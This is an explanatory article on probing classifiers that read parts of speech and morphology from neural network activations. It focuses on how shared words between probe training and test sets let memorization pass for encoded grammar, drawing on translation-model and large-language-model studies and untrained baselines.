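# Probing classifiers for linguistic properties: how they work, train/test overlap, and bias toward the features sought

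## How a probe reads linguistic properties from activations

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small supervised model that researchers train to predict a linguistic property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the activations of a larger neural network. Researchers use probes because a language model's activations for each word are a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and people can't identify the property by reading them. The larger network stays fixed while the probe is trained. When the probe predicts the property well on text outside its training set, researchers have often concluded that the network encodes the property.

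Probing is about ten years old and still in use. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) applies a probe to open models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families to test whether their activations separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Probes for single words have a weakness, because most words in the test text also occur in the training text. A probe that has only learned which label goes with each word can therefore look like one that has found grammar in the network.

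### Labels and vectors

Probing starts with text in which people have marked the property of interest. For grammar, this is usually a treebank, a corpus annotated with the structure of every sentence. Universal Dependencies, a volunteer project that applies one annotation scheme across languages, had 319 treebanks in 179 languages according to *Meet UD_Czech-PDTC* (2026). *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) describes the scheme. Every word has one of 17 part-of-speech tags and may also have morphological features, such as number or tense. One of 37 dependency relations links each word to its head, the word it depends on. The exception is the root, usually the main verb, which has no head.

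*Counting trees* (2025) illustrates the scheme with the sentence "She stayed while I lit the fire." In plain words, and with the full stop left out, the annotation comes to this:

| Word | Part of speech | Some morphological features | Dependency relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | pronoun | third person, singular | subject of *stayed* |
| stayed | verb | past tense | root |
| while | subordinating conjunction | – | marker of the clause headed by *lit* |
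| I | pronoun | first person, singular | subject of *lit* |
| lit | verb | past tense | head of an adverbial clause, attached to *stayed* |
| the | determiner | definite | determiner of *fire* |
| fire | noun | singular | object of *lit* |

These labels apply to the words as used in this sentence. In "they fire the cook", *fire* is a verb, and in "stay a while", *while* is a noun. Linguists therefore distinguish a word type, which is a distinct word form, from a word token, which is one occurrence of that form in a text. "The dog saw the cat" has five tokens but four types, because *the* occurs twice. Part of speech is a property of a token, though most types have the same tag nearly every time they occur.

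A neural network for language works in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers, or vector, that the layer below computed for a word and computes a new vector from it, using weights learned in training. The vector for a word at a given layer is called the word's activation, or representation, at that layer. To probe the network, a researcher freezes the weights so that the probing experiment can't change them, then runs each treebank sentence through the network and stores one vector per word from the layer under study.

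Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, did this for 25 models, from BERT Base with 110 million weights to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, using Universal Dependencies treebanks in six languages. These models split many words into pieces and compute a vector for each piece, so Li and Subramani used the last piece's vector to represent the word. The result is a table with one row for each word in the text, containing its vector and its treebank label.

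The researcher then splits the table by sentence, putting the rows from most sentences in a training set and the rest in a test set. The probe learns from the training set to map vectors to labels. Its score is usually its accuracy, the share of test tokens it labels correctly. Repeating the training and testing at every layer shows where in the network the property is easiest to predict. For English word endings such as plurals and past tenses, Li and Subramani's linear probes scored between roughly 90 and 100 percent at every layer.

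Older systems such as word2vec store a single vector for each word type, so a word's vector can be looked up without a sentence. *Fire* has the same vector whether it means burning or dismissing someone. This is called a static representation. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, lists the inability to distinguish such uses as one of the main limitations of static vectors. In a modern language model, the layers mix in information from the surrounding words, so the vector for *fire* changes with the sentence. This is called a contextual representation. Whether a representation is static or contextual also greatly affects how well a researcher can keep training words out of the test set.

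### The classifier

Write *h* for the vector of one token. A linear probe computes

softmax(*Ah* + *b*).

The matrix *A* has one row for each possible label. Multiplying a row by *h* gives a score for that label, and *b* adds a constant to each score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If the scores for noun, verb and determiner are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the probe predicts "noun". Training adjusts *A* and *b* to make the correct labels as probable as possible across the training tokens. Li and Subramani instead fit their linear probe by ridge regression, which has an exact solution and needs no gradual adjustment.

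A linear probe can only separate labels with flat boundaries. If nouns and verbs lie on two sides of a plane in the space of activations, it will find the plane, and if they lie in interleaved spirals it will not. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, can draw curved boundaries. In the notation of Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, an MLP probe with one hidden layer computes

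softmax(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*h*)),

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are two weight matrices and *g* is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. (The formula leaves out the added constants for brevity.)

The extra layer in an MLP probe adds many parameters. For activations of 1,024 numbers and a set of 45 tags, a linear probe has about 46,000 parameters. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units, the default size in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, has more than a million, which gives it a lot of room to store facts about individual words.

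### Where the method came from, and what a high score meant

Köhn (2015) ran one of the first experiments of this kind in *What's in an Embedding?*, using static word vectors in seven languages. Köhn trained a linear classifier to recover a word's part of speech, case, gender, number, tense and dependency label from its vector alone. Accuracy for part of speech was 94.4 percent with one popular kind of vector. Köhn interpreted such results as evidence about the geometry of the vector space, because a linear classifier can succeed only if the words of each class lie together in one convex region.

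The idea spread quickly in 2016. Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight applied it to a neural translation system to find out what syntax the system had learned without any being built in. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, worked on image recognition. They called their classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They prevented the probes from influencing the model so that the measurement would not change what was being measured. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tried to predict a sentence's length, the words in it and their order from a vector representing the whole sentence.

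What did a good score show? Belinkov, in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, collects the answers that researchers gave. Some took it as a sign of the representation's quality, others as proof that information was "readable" or "extractable", often without defining the term. Adi and colleagues stated their premise more carefully, and in the negative: if no classifier can predict a property from the vectors, the vectors do not encode it, at least in a useful way. That seems fair enough. But it is a claim about failure, and most readers of probing results want the converse, that success shows the property is there. The converse does not follow from the premise and needs an argument of its own. (Whether the network makes any use of the property is yet another question.)

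A layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer below it, because it computes everything from that layer. Yet when Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image network, their probes' error fell from 94 percent after the first block of layers to 31 percent after the last. The deeper layers had gained no information, but they had put what they had into a form that a linear classifier could use. Even a perfect probe score therefore measures how accessible a property is to a particular kind of classifier, and is a poor measure of how much information is present.

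Some of Adi and colleagues' results also depended more on the particular words than on what the sentence vectors encoded. One of their sentence representations was a plain average of word vectors, which keeps no record of order. A probe could still tell which of two words came first 70 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. They attributed this to the tendency of some words to precede others in natural English. In another task, the probe had to decide whether a given word occurred in a given sentence. When the team drew the absent words at random from the corpus, the classifiers tended to memorize which words usually went with "yes" and which with "no", and made little use of the sentence. The team fixed this by choosing absent words only from those that were present words elsewhere in the data.

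### How recognizing words can pass for reading grammar

A probe's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. The easiest to beat is the majority baseline, which gives every test token the most common label in the training data, regardless of the word. The most-frequent-tag baseline, which gives each word type the tag it had most often in the training data, is much harder to beat.

Köhn computed both and used the second as an approximate ceiling. This makes sense for static vectors because a word has the same vector in every sentence, so the classifier must always give it the same label. The better vectors came close to this ceiling on all of Köhn's tasks. But a lookup table of words and tags would reach this ceiling exactly, so accuracy alone cannot rule out that the classifier is acting as one. Lookup is unlikely to be the full explanation, since a linear classifier on 200 numbers has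 limited room for such a table.

In an invented example, the training text is "the dog slept", "the cat saw fire" and "a dog lit the fire". It contains twelve tokens of eight types, each tagged as a determiner, noun or verb. A hypothetical probe can identify which word an activation belongs to, but nothing else. From the training text it stores a list: *the* and *a* are determiners, *dog*, *cat* and *fire* are nouns, and *slept*, *saw* and *lit* are verbs.

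The test text is "the dog lit a lamp" and "the cat saw the saw". Nine of the ten tokens are words on the list. The stored tag is right for eight of them and wrong for the second *saw*, which is a noun. *Lamp* is not on the list, so the probe guesses among three tags and has a one-in-three chance of being right. The expected score is 8⅓ out of 10, or 83 percent. The majority baseline, which labels every word a noun, scores 40 percent. A researcher who compared only these two scores might well report that the network encodes parts of speech, even though this probe used only word identity.

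In general, let *s* be the share of test tokens whose type occurred in training, *m* the accuracy of the remembered label on those tokens, and *c* the accuracy of guessing on the rest. A purely memorizing probe then scores about

*s* × *m* + (1 − *s*) × *c*.

Hewitt and Liang give the same sum for tasks that assign each word type one random label. In these tasks, the remembered label is always right, so *m* is 1.

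In a more realistic example, again with invented figures, 95 percent of test tokens are familiar, the remembered tag is right for 92 percent of those, and guessing is right for 20 percent of the rest. The probe's accuracy is then 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 88.4 percent. It drops to 56 percent if only half the test tokens are familiar, and to 20 percent if none are. A probe that read a real code for nouns and verbs in the activations should lose much less accuracy as the share of familiar words falls. Actual probes probably do some of both, and a single accuracy score doesn't show how much of each.

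*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) calls the two routes generalization and memorization, and notes that contextual vectors only partly prevent memorization. The vector for *dog* differs from sentence to sentence, so the probe never receives exactly the same input twice, which makes memorization harder. But the vector still strongly encodes the word's identity, and a strong enough classifier can recover it.

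### Why the shared words are hard to remove

The obvious remedy is to test the probe on words it has never seen. Millière assumes this in a short description of the procedure, where the probe assigns tags to "new unseen words". But splitting a corpus by sentence does not guarantee that the test words are new.

Word overlap between training and test sets is easy to avoid with static vectors, because the researcher can divide the vocabulary into two lists, train on one and test on the other. Contextual vectors exist only for words in sentences, so the network has to process whole sentences for both sets, and any normal English training and test sets will share *the*, *of*, *is* and the comma. A researcher can discard the vectors of selected words after running the complete sentences, but those words will already have influenced the vectors of their neighbors.

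Another option is to keep the split and score the probe only on test words that do not occur in the training set, but nearly all of those words will be rare. If a word appears in one sentence out of every 1,000, independently across sentences, the chance that it is missing from 10,000 training sentences is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. For a word that appears in one sentence out of 10,000, the chance is 37 percent, and for one in 100,000 it is 90 percent. The score therefore leaves out determiners, auxiliaries and common prepositions, and mostly covers names and uncommon nouns.

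A low score on unseen words may mean that the probe memorized the words in its training set. It may also mean that the unseen words are rarer and therefore harder, for instance because they appeared too rarely in the network's own training data for it to form good representations of them. Li and Subramani found that their probes did well on frequent base words and inflectional categories, and that rarer ones accounted for most of the errors. A plain comparison of seen and unseen words therefore mixes the effects of memorization and frequency, and *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* rejects it for that reason.

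People easily confuse train/test overlap with pretraining overlap. Belinkov's formal definition of probing includes two datasets: the original dataset, on which the network trained, and the probing dataset, on which the researcher trains and tests the probe. Train/test overlap lies entirely within the probing dataset, while pretraining overlap means that the probe's sentences also occurred in the network's training text.

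Adi and colleagues created pretraining overlap deliberately by taking all 200,000 of their probing sentences from the text used to train their sentence encoders. They wanted to examine the encoders on what were presumably their best vectors. This may make the encoders look slightly better than they would on fresh text, but it did not expose them to the probe's labels, and the probe still trained and tested on separate sentences. A probe's training and test sentences can also share vocabulary without pretraining overlap. In *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, the translation network trained on one Czech corpus and the probe on another, yet the probe's training and test sentences shared most of their everyday words. For a model such as Llama 3.1, which trained on some 15 trillion tokens, an outsider can hardly rule out pretraining overlap with a public treebank.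 Newly written test sentences would remove that overlap, but they would still contain many words from the probe's training data.

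## Shared words in the probing of translation models

Neural translation systems were an attractive early case for probing because they learn from pairs of sentences, without grammatical labels. A typical system of the time had an encoder, which computed one vector for each word of the source sentence, and a decoder, which produced the translation from those vectors. If the encoder's vectors separate singular nouns from plural ones, the distinction presumably emerged because it helps with translation. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) probed such encoders for part of speech and for morphology, the changes in a word's form that mark features such as number, gender and tense.

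They trained their systems on transcripts of TED talks, with Arabic, German, French and Czech as source languages and English as the usual target. The encoder had two layers of LSTM, a recurrent network that works through a sentence word by word and updates a state vector at each step. Below them was layer 0, the word embeddings, which are static vectors. The team froze the encoder and trained an MLP probe on each layer. In one task the probe predicted a part of speech. In another it predicted a full morphological tag, which packs all of a word's features into a single label (the Arabic data had 1,969 of these). Part-of-speech accuracy, in percent, came out as follows for encoders that read whole words and translated into English:

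| Source language | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 91.1 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| French | 92.1 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Czech | 76.3 | 77.0 | 75.7 |

Layer 1 did best in all three languages, and also for full morphological tags in German. Yet systems with two layers translated better than systems with one. Belinkov and colleagues concluded that lower layers capture word structure better, and suggested that higher layers focus more on meaning.

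Their other main finding was that an Arabic encoder learned more about Arabic word forms when it translated into English than into Hebrew, even though Hebrew has a rich morphology similar to that of Arabic. The probes' accuracy on full Arabic tags was 67.7 percent with English as the target and 65.2 percent with Hebrew. The researchers' explanation was that English is easier to translate into, so the whole system is better and its vectors are more informative. They also trained a network to reproduce its Arabic input. It did so almost perfectly, but its vectors were worse for tagging, so a high output score alone does not guarantee good vectors.

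In all these experiments, the probe's training and test sets contained different sentences but shared much of their vocabulary. The team did examine unseen words, but to compare encoders that read whole words with encoders that read letters. For Arabic parts of speech, reading letters raised accuracy by 14.3 points overall and by 37.6 points on words absent from training. These gains don't measure memorization by the probe, since a whole-word encoder has no specific vector for a word outside its vocabulary. They do show that results on new words can differ greatly from the average over all test words.

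Shared words probably don't help every layer equally. A probe can recall a word's label most easily from the static vectors of layer 0, and such recall may account for much of the 92.1 percent for French embeddings. It could also explain the small advantage of layer 1 over layer 2, if a word's identity is easier to read from layer 1. An ordinary sentence split can't rule this out.

### A meaningless label on French words

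In *The Lazy Encoder*, Bisazza and Tump (2018) returned to these questions with French as the source language and Italian, German and English as targets. They used only the French sentences of the European Parliament's proceedings that had translations in all three languages, so that every encoder received the same text. Each system trained on 1.3 million sentence pairs. The encoders had three LSTM layers, vectors of 1,000 numbers and a vocabulary of the 30,000 most frequent words. Bisazza and Tump kept words whole so that an encoder, without access to the *-s* on a plural, would have to infer number from how the word is used.

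Bisazza and Tump trained a separate linear probe, a logistic regression, for each of three features. The gender and number probes covered nouns and adjectives, and the tense probe sorted verbs into present, future, imperfect and simple past. They trained the probes on vectors from 50,000 sentences and tested them on vectors from 2,500 others. They took the labels from a dictionary of French word forms and dropped any word that was ambiguous for the feature being probed. For gender, that would exclude *livre*, which is masculine when it means a book and feminine when it means a pound.

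Dropping ambiguous words made the comparison between static and contextual vectors fair, but it also made memorization more effective, because a word seen in training now always had the same label in the test set.

To find out how serious this was, Bisazza and Tump invented a feature. They assigned a dummy label to a random half of the vocabulary, so that each word either had it or lacked it for no reason at all. Nothing in a word's grammar, meaning or use could predict this label, and guessing would give about 50 percent. From the word embeddings, a linear probe predicted it with 86 percent accuracy and a nonlinear probe with 98 percent. (Hewitt and Liang later turned random labels into a general test of probes.)

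The nonlinear probe's 98 percent is easy to accept, because the probe has plenty of parameters. The linear probe's 86 percent is more surprising, because a linear probe for a yes-or-no label on 1,000 numbers has only about a thousand weights, far too few to store arbitrary labels for 30,000 words. But the data contain one vector per token, and a small set of common words makes up most of the tokens in any text. A probe can still score very well if it gets the most common one or two thousand words right and does little better than guess on the rest, which is presumably what happened here.

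To avoid this overlap, Bisazza and Tump randomly divided the vocabulary into two lists of 15,000 types. The encoder still processed complete sentences, but the probe trained only on vectors of words from one list and was tested only on vectors of words from the other. If *pomme* (apple) was on the test list, the probe never trained on a vector for *pomme*, however often the word occurred in the training sentences. They repeated every experiment with five random divisions and averaged the results. They applied the same filter to the contextual vectors, which they took from the top LSTM layer.

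Without shared words, accuracy on the embeddings was about the same as the majority baseline for gender, number and tense, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. The contextual vectors stayed clearly above the baseline for all three features. A probe could recover labels assigned by coin toss from the embeddings 86 percent of the time, but the embeddings did not measurably help it tell whether a new word was singular or plural. The embeddings of frequent words did no better, so rare words did not explain the result. A small MLP gave results consistent with those of the linear probe.

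One kind of overlap remained because the lists separated word forms. *Pomme* could be on one list and *pommes* on the other, and both are feminine. This could only have raised the scores for gender, but the embeddings still stayed near the baseline.

The effect of the target language also differed with the contextual vectors, where it was significant only for gender. The French–Italian encoder scored highest, followed by the French–German one and then the French–English one. Italian nouns often have the same gender as their French counterparts, German gender is mostly unrelated, and English nouns have none. Bisazza and Tump then replaced every gender-marked word in the Italian text with its masculine form and trained a new system. Its translations scored slightly higher than the original system's, but the probe's accuracy on French gender fell sharply. Relatedness between French and Italian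 therefore can't be the main cause. The encoder represented gender well when the system had to mark gender in a similar way in the target text.

This is nearly the opposite of the earlier result that an easy target language produces better vectors. Bisazza and Tump pointed out that the earlier differences were very small, possibly not significant, and based on all morphological features at once. That seems fair for German and Czech sources, where replacing English with Arabic as the target lowered scores by 0.8 and 0.5 points. It is less obviously fair for the 2.5-point difference between Hebrew and English. The two teams also used different source languages and splits, so it isn't clear which difference accounts for the disagreement.

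### Making seen and unseen words comparable

Removing shared words keeps memorization out of the score, but it doesn't show how much memorization there was. Rosa, Musil and Mareček set out to measure it in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*. To keep word frequency out of the comparison, they let chance decide which words the probe would see:

1. Divide the probe's training sentences at random into two halves, the "seen" sentences and the "unseen" sentences.
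2. Train the probe on the seen sentences only.
3. Run the probe on a separate test set.
4. Define the seen words as those that occur in the seen sentences and not in the unseen ones.
5. Define the unseen words as those that occur in the unseen sentences and not in the seen ones.
6. Compute the probe's accuracy on the seen words and on the unseen words in the test set, and ignore all other words.

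Because swapping the two halves would swap the two groups of words, the groups have, on average, the same frequencies and the same mix of nouns, verbs and names. If the probe uses only a general encoding of part of speech, it should do equally well on both. The difference between the two accuracies measures memorization.

Rosa and colleagues tried this on a Czech–English translation system. It was a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with a vocabulary of 25,000 whole words. They probed its word embeddings and the output of its encoder for part of speech, with a linear probe and with an MLP, and repeated each measurement ten times with new random halves. The table gives accuracy on seen words, accuracy on unseen words and, in brackets, the gap in percentage points. (Some gaps differ by 0.1 from what the rounded accuracies would give.)

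| Vectors and probe | 50 training sentences | 1,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, linear | 98.5 / 74.3 (24.1) | 97.0 / 82.8 (14.2) | 93.5 / 88.0 (5.4) |
| Static, MLP | 98.5 / 76.6 (21.8) | 97.7 / 89.8 (7.9) | 98.4 / 94.2 (4.1) |
| Contextual, linear | 90.5 / 87.3 (3.3) | 94.7 / 93.9 (0.8) | 95.8 / 95.9 (0.0) |
| Contextual, MLP | 97.7 / 93.3 (4.4) | 96.8 / 94.9 (1.9) | 97.7 / 96.1 (1.6) |

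The gap was largest, at 24.1 points, for static embeddings with a linear probe and 50 training sentences. With an MLP and 30,000 sentences, it was still 4.1 points. It disappeared only for contextual vectors with a linear probe and 30,000 sentences. The figures for 50 sentences are rough because accuracy on unseen words varied a lot between repetitions, but the 24.1-point gap is much larger than the standard deviation of 7.6 points for static embeddings with a linear probe.

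With 50 training sentences, the linear probe scored 98.5 percent on seen words from static embeddings and 90.5 percent from contextual vectors. On unseen words, it scored 74.3 percent from the embeddings and 87.3 percent from the contextual vectors. Memorization can thus change which representation appears to encode part of speech better, as well as inflate both scores.

Rosa and colleagues concluded that the stronger classifier memorizes more. Their results support this for contextual vectors, where the MLP always had the larger gap. For static embeddings, however, the MLP had the smaller gap at every training size. Its accuracy on seen words stayed near 98 percent, and it did much better than the linear probe on unseen ones, perhaps because it had enough capacity both to store individual words and to learn a curved boundary that carried over to new words. A probe can therefore memorize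 a good deal and still have a small gap, as long as it also generalizes well.

### The words that the method misses

A word counts as unseen only if every training sentence that contains it lands in the unseen half. A word that occurs in *n* sentences has about a (1/2)ⁿ chance of being unseen, and the same chance of counting as seen. A word in three sentences has a 1 in 8 chance of being unseen. With ten sentences the chance is 1 in 1,024, and ten repetitions would give the word only about a 1 percent chance of being unseen at least once. With twenty sentences the chance is less than one in a million, so common prepositions, pronouns and punctuation marks never enter the measurement.

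The size of the training set also affects which words qualify. A word that occurs in one sentence out of every 1,000 will typically occur once if the two halves together contain 1,000 sentences, and it is then certain to count as either seen or unseen. If the halves contain 30,000 sentences, the word will occur about thirty times and has roughly one chance in a billion of being unseen. The gap is therefore measured on fairly ordinary words when the training set is small and on rare words when it is large. This change of words, rather than a change in how the probe works, may explain some of the narrowing from left to right in the table.

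Rosa and colleagues defended the neglect of very frequent words. They argued that a network is likely to treat *the* or *of* as a special case but must rely on general categories for rare words, so those categories should be easiest to find in the vectors of rare words. But they called the underrepresentation of medium-frequency words, such as ordinary nouns and verbs, a shortcoming. The French method covers these words because it discards individual vectors and keeps the sentences.

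But they worried about keeping the sentences. Take *la pomme est petite* (the apple is small), with *petite* on the training list and *pomme* on the test list. When the encoder reaches *petite*, its state already contains information about *pomme*. The probe trains on that state with the label "feminine", so it could learn to associate traces of *pomme* with "feminine" before being tested on *pomme* itself. This can't happen in the Czech design, because the unseen words never occur in the sentences used to train the probe. Neither study measured how large the effect was. It can't have affected the French embeddings, which are the same in every sentence. It could only have raised the scores of the contextual vectors, so the positive half of the French result is less secure than the negative half.

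### Two verdicts on static embeddings

The two studies appear to disagree about static embeddings. In the French systems, these did no better than the majority baseline on unseen words. In the Czech system, with 30,000 training sentences, a linear probe classified 88.0 percent of unseen words correctly and an MLP 94.2 percent. Rosa and colleagues gave no majority baseline, but always answering "noun" is unlikely to reach 94 percent.

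But the main reason is probably that the studies probed different properties. Part of speech strongly affects where a word goes in a sentence and how it is translated, so giving nouns and verbs different embeddings should help a translation system. Encoding gender or number in the embeddings should help less. Knowing that *pomme* is feminine is little help in translating it into English, and the article before a French noun usually shows its number, so the LSTM layers can supply number from context. The systems also differed in architecture and source language, and no one has tested both kinds of property with both methods on one model.

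The translation task may also play a role. Köhn had found that ordinary word vectors, which are trained on text in a single language, contain a good deal of morphology, in French among other languages. Bisazza and Tump therefore called their result surprising, and suggested that the translation encoders might leave morphology out of the embeddings to make room for meaning. The French study does not show that static vectors in general lack grammar.

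### Morphology in large language models

Recent work on larger models has mostly kept the ordinary split. Li and Subramani gave the training and test sets a similar mix of categories, but did not describe keeping the words in the two sets separate. They instead measured memorization by giving each word form a random label and training the same probes on those labels.

Their results for the embedding layer look much like the French coin toss. At that layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama model, a linear probe predicted English inflection with 91.2 percent accuracy and the random labels with 87.1 percent. A quarter of the way up the network, accuracy was 97.1 percent on inflection and only 45.5 percent on random labels. In BERT Base, whose vectors have 768 numbers to Llama's 4,096, accuracy at the embedding layer was 93.4 percent on inflection and 58.6 percent on random labels. Longer vectors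 let even a linear probe memorize more words. A curve showing that inflection is readable at every layer of Llama is therefore much stronger evidence for the middle layers than for the bottom ones.

Li and Subramani also trained probes to predict a word's lexeme, the dictionary word it belongs to, so *walked* has the label *walk*. The data for this task can't be split by lexeme, because a probe can't predict a label that was absent from its training data. At most, a researcher could train on some forms of a word and test on others.

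English tense poses a similar problem. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) probed Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for tense and for aspect, the difference between *she drove*, *she was driving* and *she had driven*. They trained linear probes on the sum of the word vectors in each sentence, scaled for length. The training data were 1,543 sentences, some from newspapers and others written by GPT-4o to fill out rare categories. The 281 test sentences came from another collection, BIG-bench. The best probes had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 1.0 for tense and 0.98 for aspect.

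Testing on a separate collection is a stricter check than dividing a single one, but the training and test sentences still share the words that most clearly indicate tense. English marks the future largely with *will* and the perfect with *has*, *have* and *had*. Scores were already above 90 percent at the embedding layer, before the model had combined any words, and a probe that only detected *will* could account for much of that. Giving the training and test sets separate vocabularies wouldn't help, because removing *will* from either set would leave it with hardly any future sentences.

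Word identity fades only partly as a large model mixes in more context, so a probe can memorize words at any layer, and overlap can still matter in the higher ones. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recover the input token from its vector at each layer of models from the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families, and of two models built to produce text embeddings. Recovery was very accurate in the earliest layers and weakest around the middle, then improved before declining near the output. In Li and Subramani's Llama model, a linear probe still identified the lexeme 75 percent of the time at the last layer.

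### Stricter splits and a probe within one word

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, probed the output matrix of Pythia, a family of open language models. The matrix has one static vector for each token in the vocabulary. They trained probes to predict broad categories taken from the dictionary database WordNet, such as whether a noun names an animal. They first split the tokens at random into training and test sets. Pythia has separate tokens for *dog*, *Dog* and *dog* with a space in front, so variants of the same word could end up in both sets. For 37 percent of the test tokens that belonged to a category, the training set contained such a variant.

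He and colleagues then repeated the experiment with all variants of a word on the same side of the train/test split. In the smallest Pythia model they examined, the median accuracy over 35 categories fell from 87.4 to 84.1 percent, where chance is 50, so most of the original result remained. But accuracy on nouns for relations, a category with only 24 tokens from 14 words, fell to exactly 50 percent at every stage of the model's training. Overlap can therefore account for the whole result in one category even when the average loss is modest.

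When each example contains two words, keeping the training and test words separate means discarding some examples. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) studies pairs such as *body* and *leg*, where one thing is part of the other. It divides the dictionary forms into a training list and a test list, and discards every pair with one word on each. If 80 percent of the words are on the training list and pairs form independently of the lists, 64 percent of the pairs can be used for training and 4 percent for testing, and the other 32 percent are discarded.

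Models that split words into pieces create another kind of overlap. If a model splits both *jumped* and *blinked* before *-ed*, a probe on the vector of the last piece may learn only that *-ed* goes with the past tense. It would then succeed on *blinked* without having seen the word. Rosa and colleagues avoided the issue by using whole words, and left other researchers to decide whether memorizing pieces is a problem for their language and model. The extreme case is ByT5, which reads text as single bytes. *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) compares it with a model that reads word pieces, on 43 morphological tasks in 17 languages. ByT5 reads all English words as sequences of the same few dozen bytes, so no train/test split could keep the units apart. It isn't obvious that researchers should try to separate them, since reading the ending is a good way to recognize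 a past tense, but it would be misleading to report this as evidence of something more abstract.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, took a different approach and probed within a single word. Where Bisazza and Tump had dropped ambiguous words, this team used only ambiguous ones, such as *walk*, which can be a noun or a verb. They found 78 word forms that occurred at least ten times in each role in a set of English treebanks, and split the average vector of word *i* in class *c* into four parts:

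*M*(*i*, *c*) = *μ* + *α*(*i*) + *β*(*c*) + *γ*(*i*, *c*).

Here *μ* is the overall average, *α* is what uses of *walk* have in common, *β* is what verbs have in common, and *γ* is what is particular to *walk* as a verb. The team made the same calculation for nouns used as subjects and as objects. Across the two properties and six models, word identity accounted for 19 to 38 percent of the variation among token vectors and grammatical class for only 1 to 3 percent. A probe can still find a property that accounts for so little, but word identity gives it much more variation to use.

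The team then trained a probe to separate the noun uses of a word from its verb uses, one word at a time. The probe can't succeed by recognizing a word such as *walk*, because the noun and verb examples all use that same word. The team also removed the direction that nouns and verbs share across words. In Pythia 1.4B the probe was right 94 percent of the time, against 50 percent when the team shuffled the labels within each word. For subjects and objects it was right 84 percent of the time, against 52 percent with shuffled labels.

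This is good evidence that the model distinguishes the two uses of a word, and the probe can't have achieved it by recalling the word's own label. But the result doesn't cover the thousands of words that are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs. Because the team removed the shared direction, the 94 percent also isn't evidence on whether the model has one code for verbs that would carry over from *walk* to a new word. The probe could also be using neighboring words. *Walk* often follows *to* when it is a verb and *a* when it is a noun, and a probe could learn to detect traces of those words in the vector for *walk*.

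## Probing an untrained network for parts of speech

A researcher can also keep the ordinary data and apply the probe to an untrained baseline, a network with the same architecture as the one under study but with random weights. The baseline has never been trained on text, so it can't have learned grammar. If a probe still predicts parts of speech well from its activations, the probe must have learned the task from its own labeled data, and the network has only preserved the words' identities and positions.

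*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compares training tasks using this baseline. Zhang and Bowman trained LSTM encoders to translate English into German, predict the next word (language modeling), predict a neighboring sentence (skip-thought) or reproduce the input sentence (autoencoding). The training text came from one translation competition and ranged from 1 million to 63 million sentences, with at most 5 million for translation. Most encoders had two layers and read each sentence in both directions. For language modeling, they trained one model from left to right and another from right to left, then joined their vectors. The untrained encoder had random weights between −0.1 and 0.1.

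The probe, an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, received the vector of one token. Its labels came from about 50,000 sentences of the *Wall Street Journal*, annotated with 45 part-of-speech tags and, separately, with 1,327 supertags from Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG). A supertag specifies what a word must combine with. *The* has the supertag NP/N because it combines with a noun (N) on its right to form a noun phrase (NP). In "she was running the office", *running* has the supertag (S\NP)/NP because it needs a noun phrase on its right and another on its left to form a sentence (S). In "she was running", it needs nothing on its right, so its supertag is S\NP, although its part of speech is the same. Together, the supertags of a sentence leave only a few possible ways to parse it, so predicting them requires much more context than predicting parts of speech.

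Zhang and Bowman trained the probe on 100, 10 and 1 percent of the labeled sentences. The table gives the accuracy in percent for each encoder's best layer and version, with the most-frequent-tag baseline in the last row.

| Encoder | Part of speech, all data | 10% | 1% | Supertags, all data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, both directions | 97.0 | 96.1 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 83.9 |
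| Translation | 96.0 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 88.9 | 81.2 |
| Skip-thought | 95.6 | 94.0 | 90.2 | 90.3 | 86.1 | 78.4 |
| Autoencoder | 93.1 | 90.3 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 78.9 | 69.8 |
| Untrained | 93.8 | 90.6 | 79.5 | 85.4 | 77.0 | 62.0 |
| Most frequent tag | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |

With all the data, the untrained encoder came within 3.2 points of the best model on parts of speech and within 7.7 points on supertags. It also beat every autoencoder. With 1 percent of the data, it fell below all the trained encoders and below the most-frequent-tag baseline on both tasks. (A few of the weaker autoencoders and skip-thought models fell below that baseline too, but only on parts of speech.)

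### How random weights keep track of words

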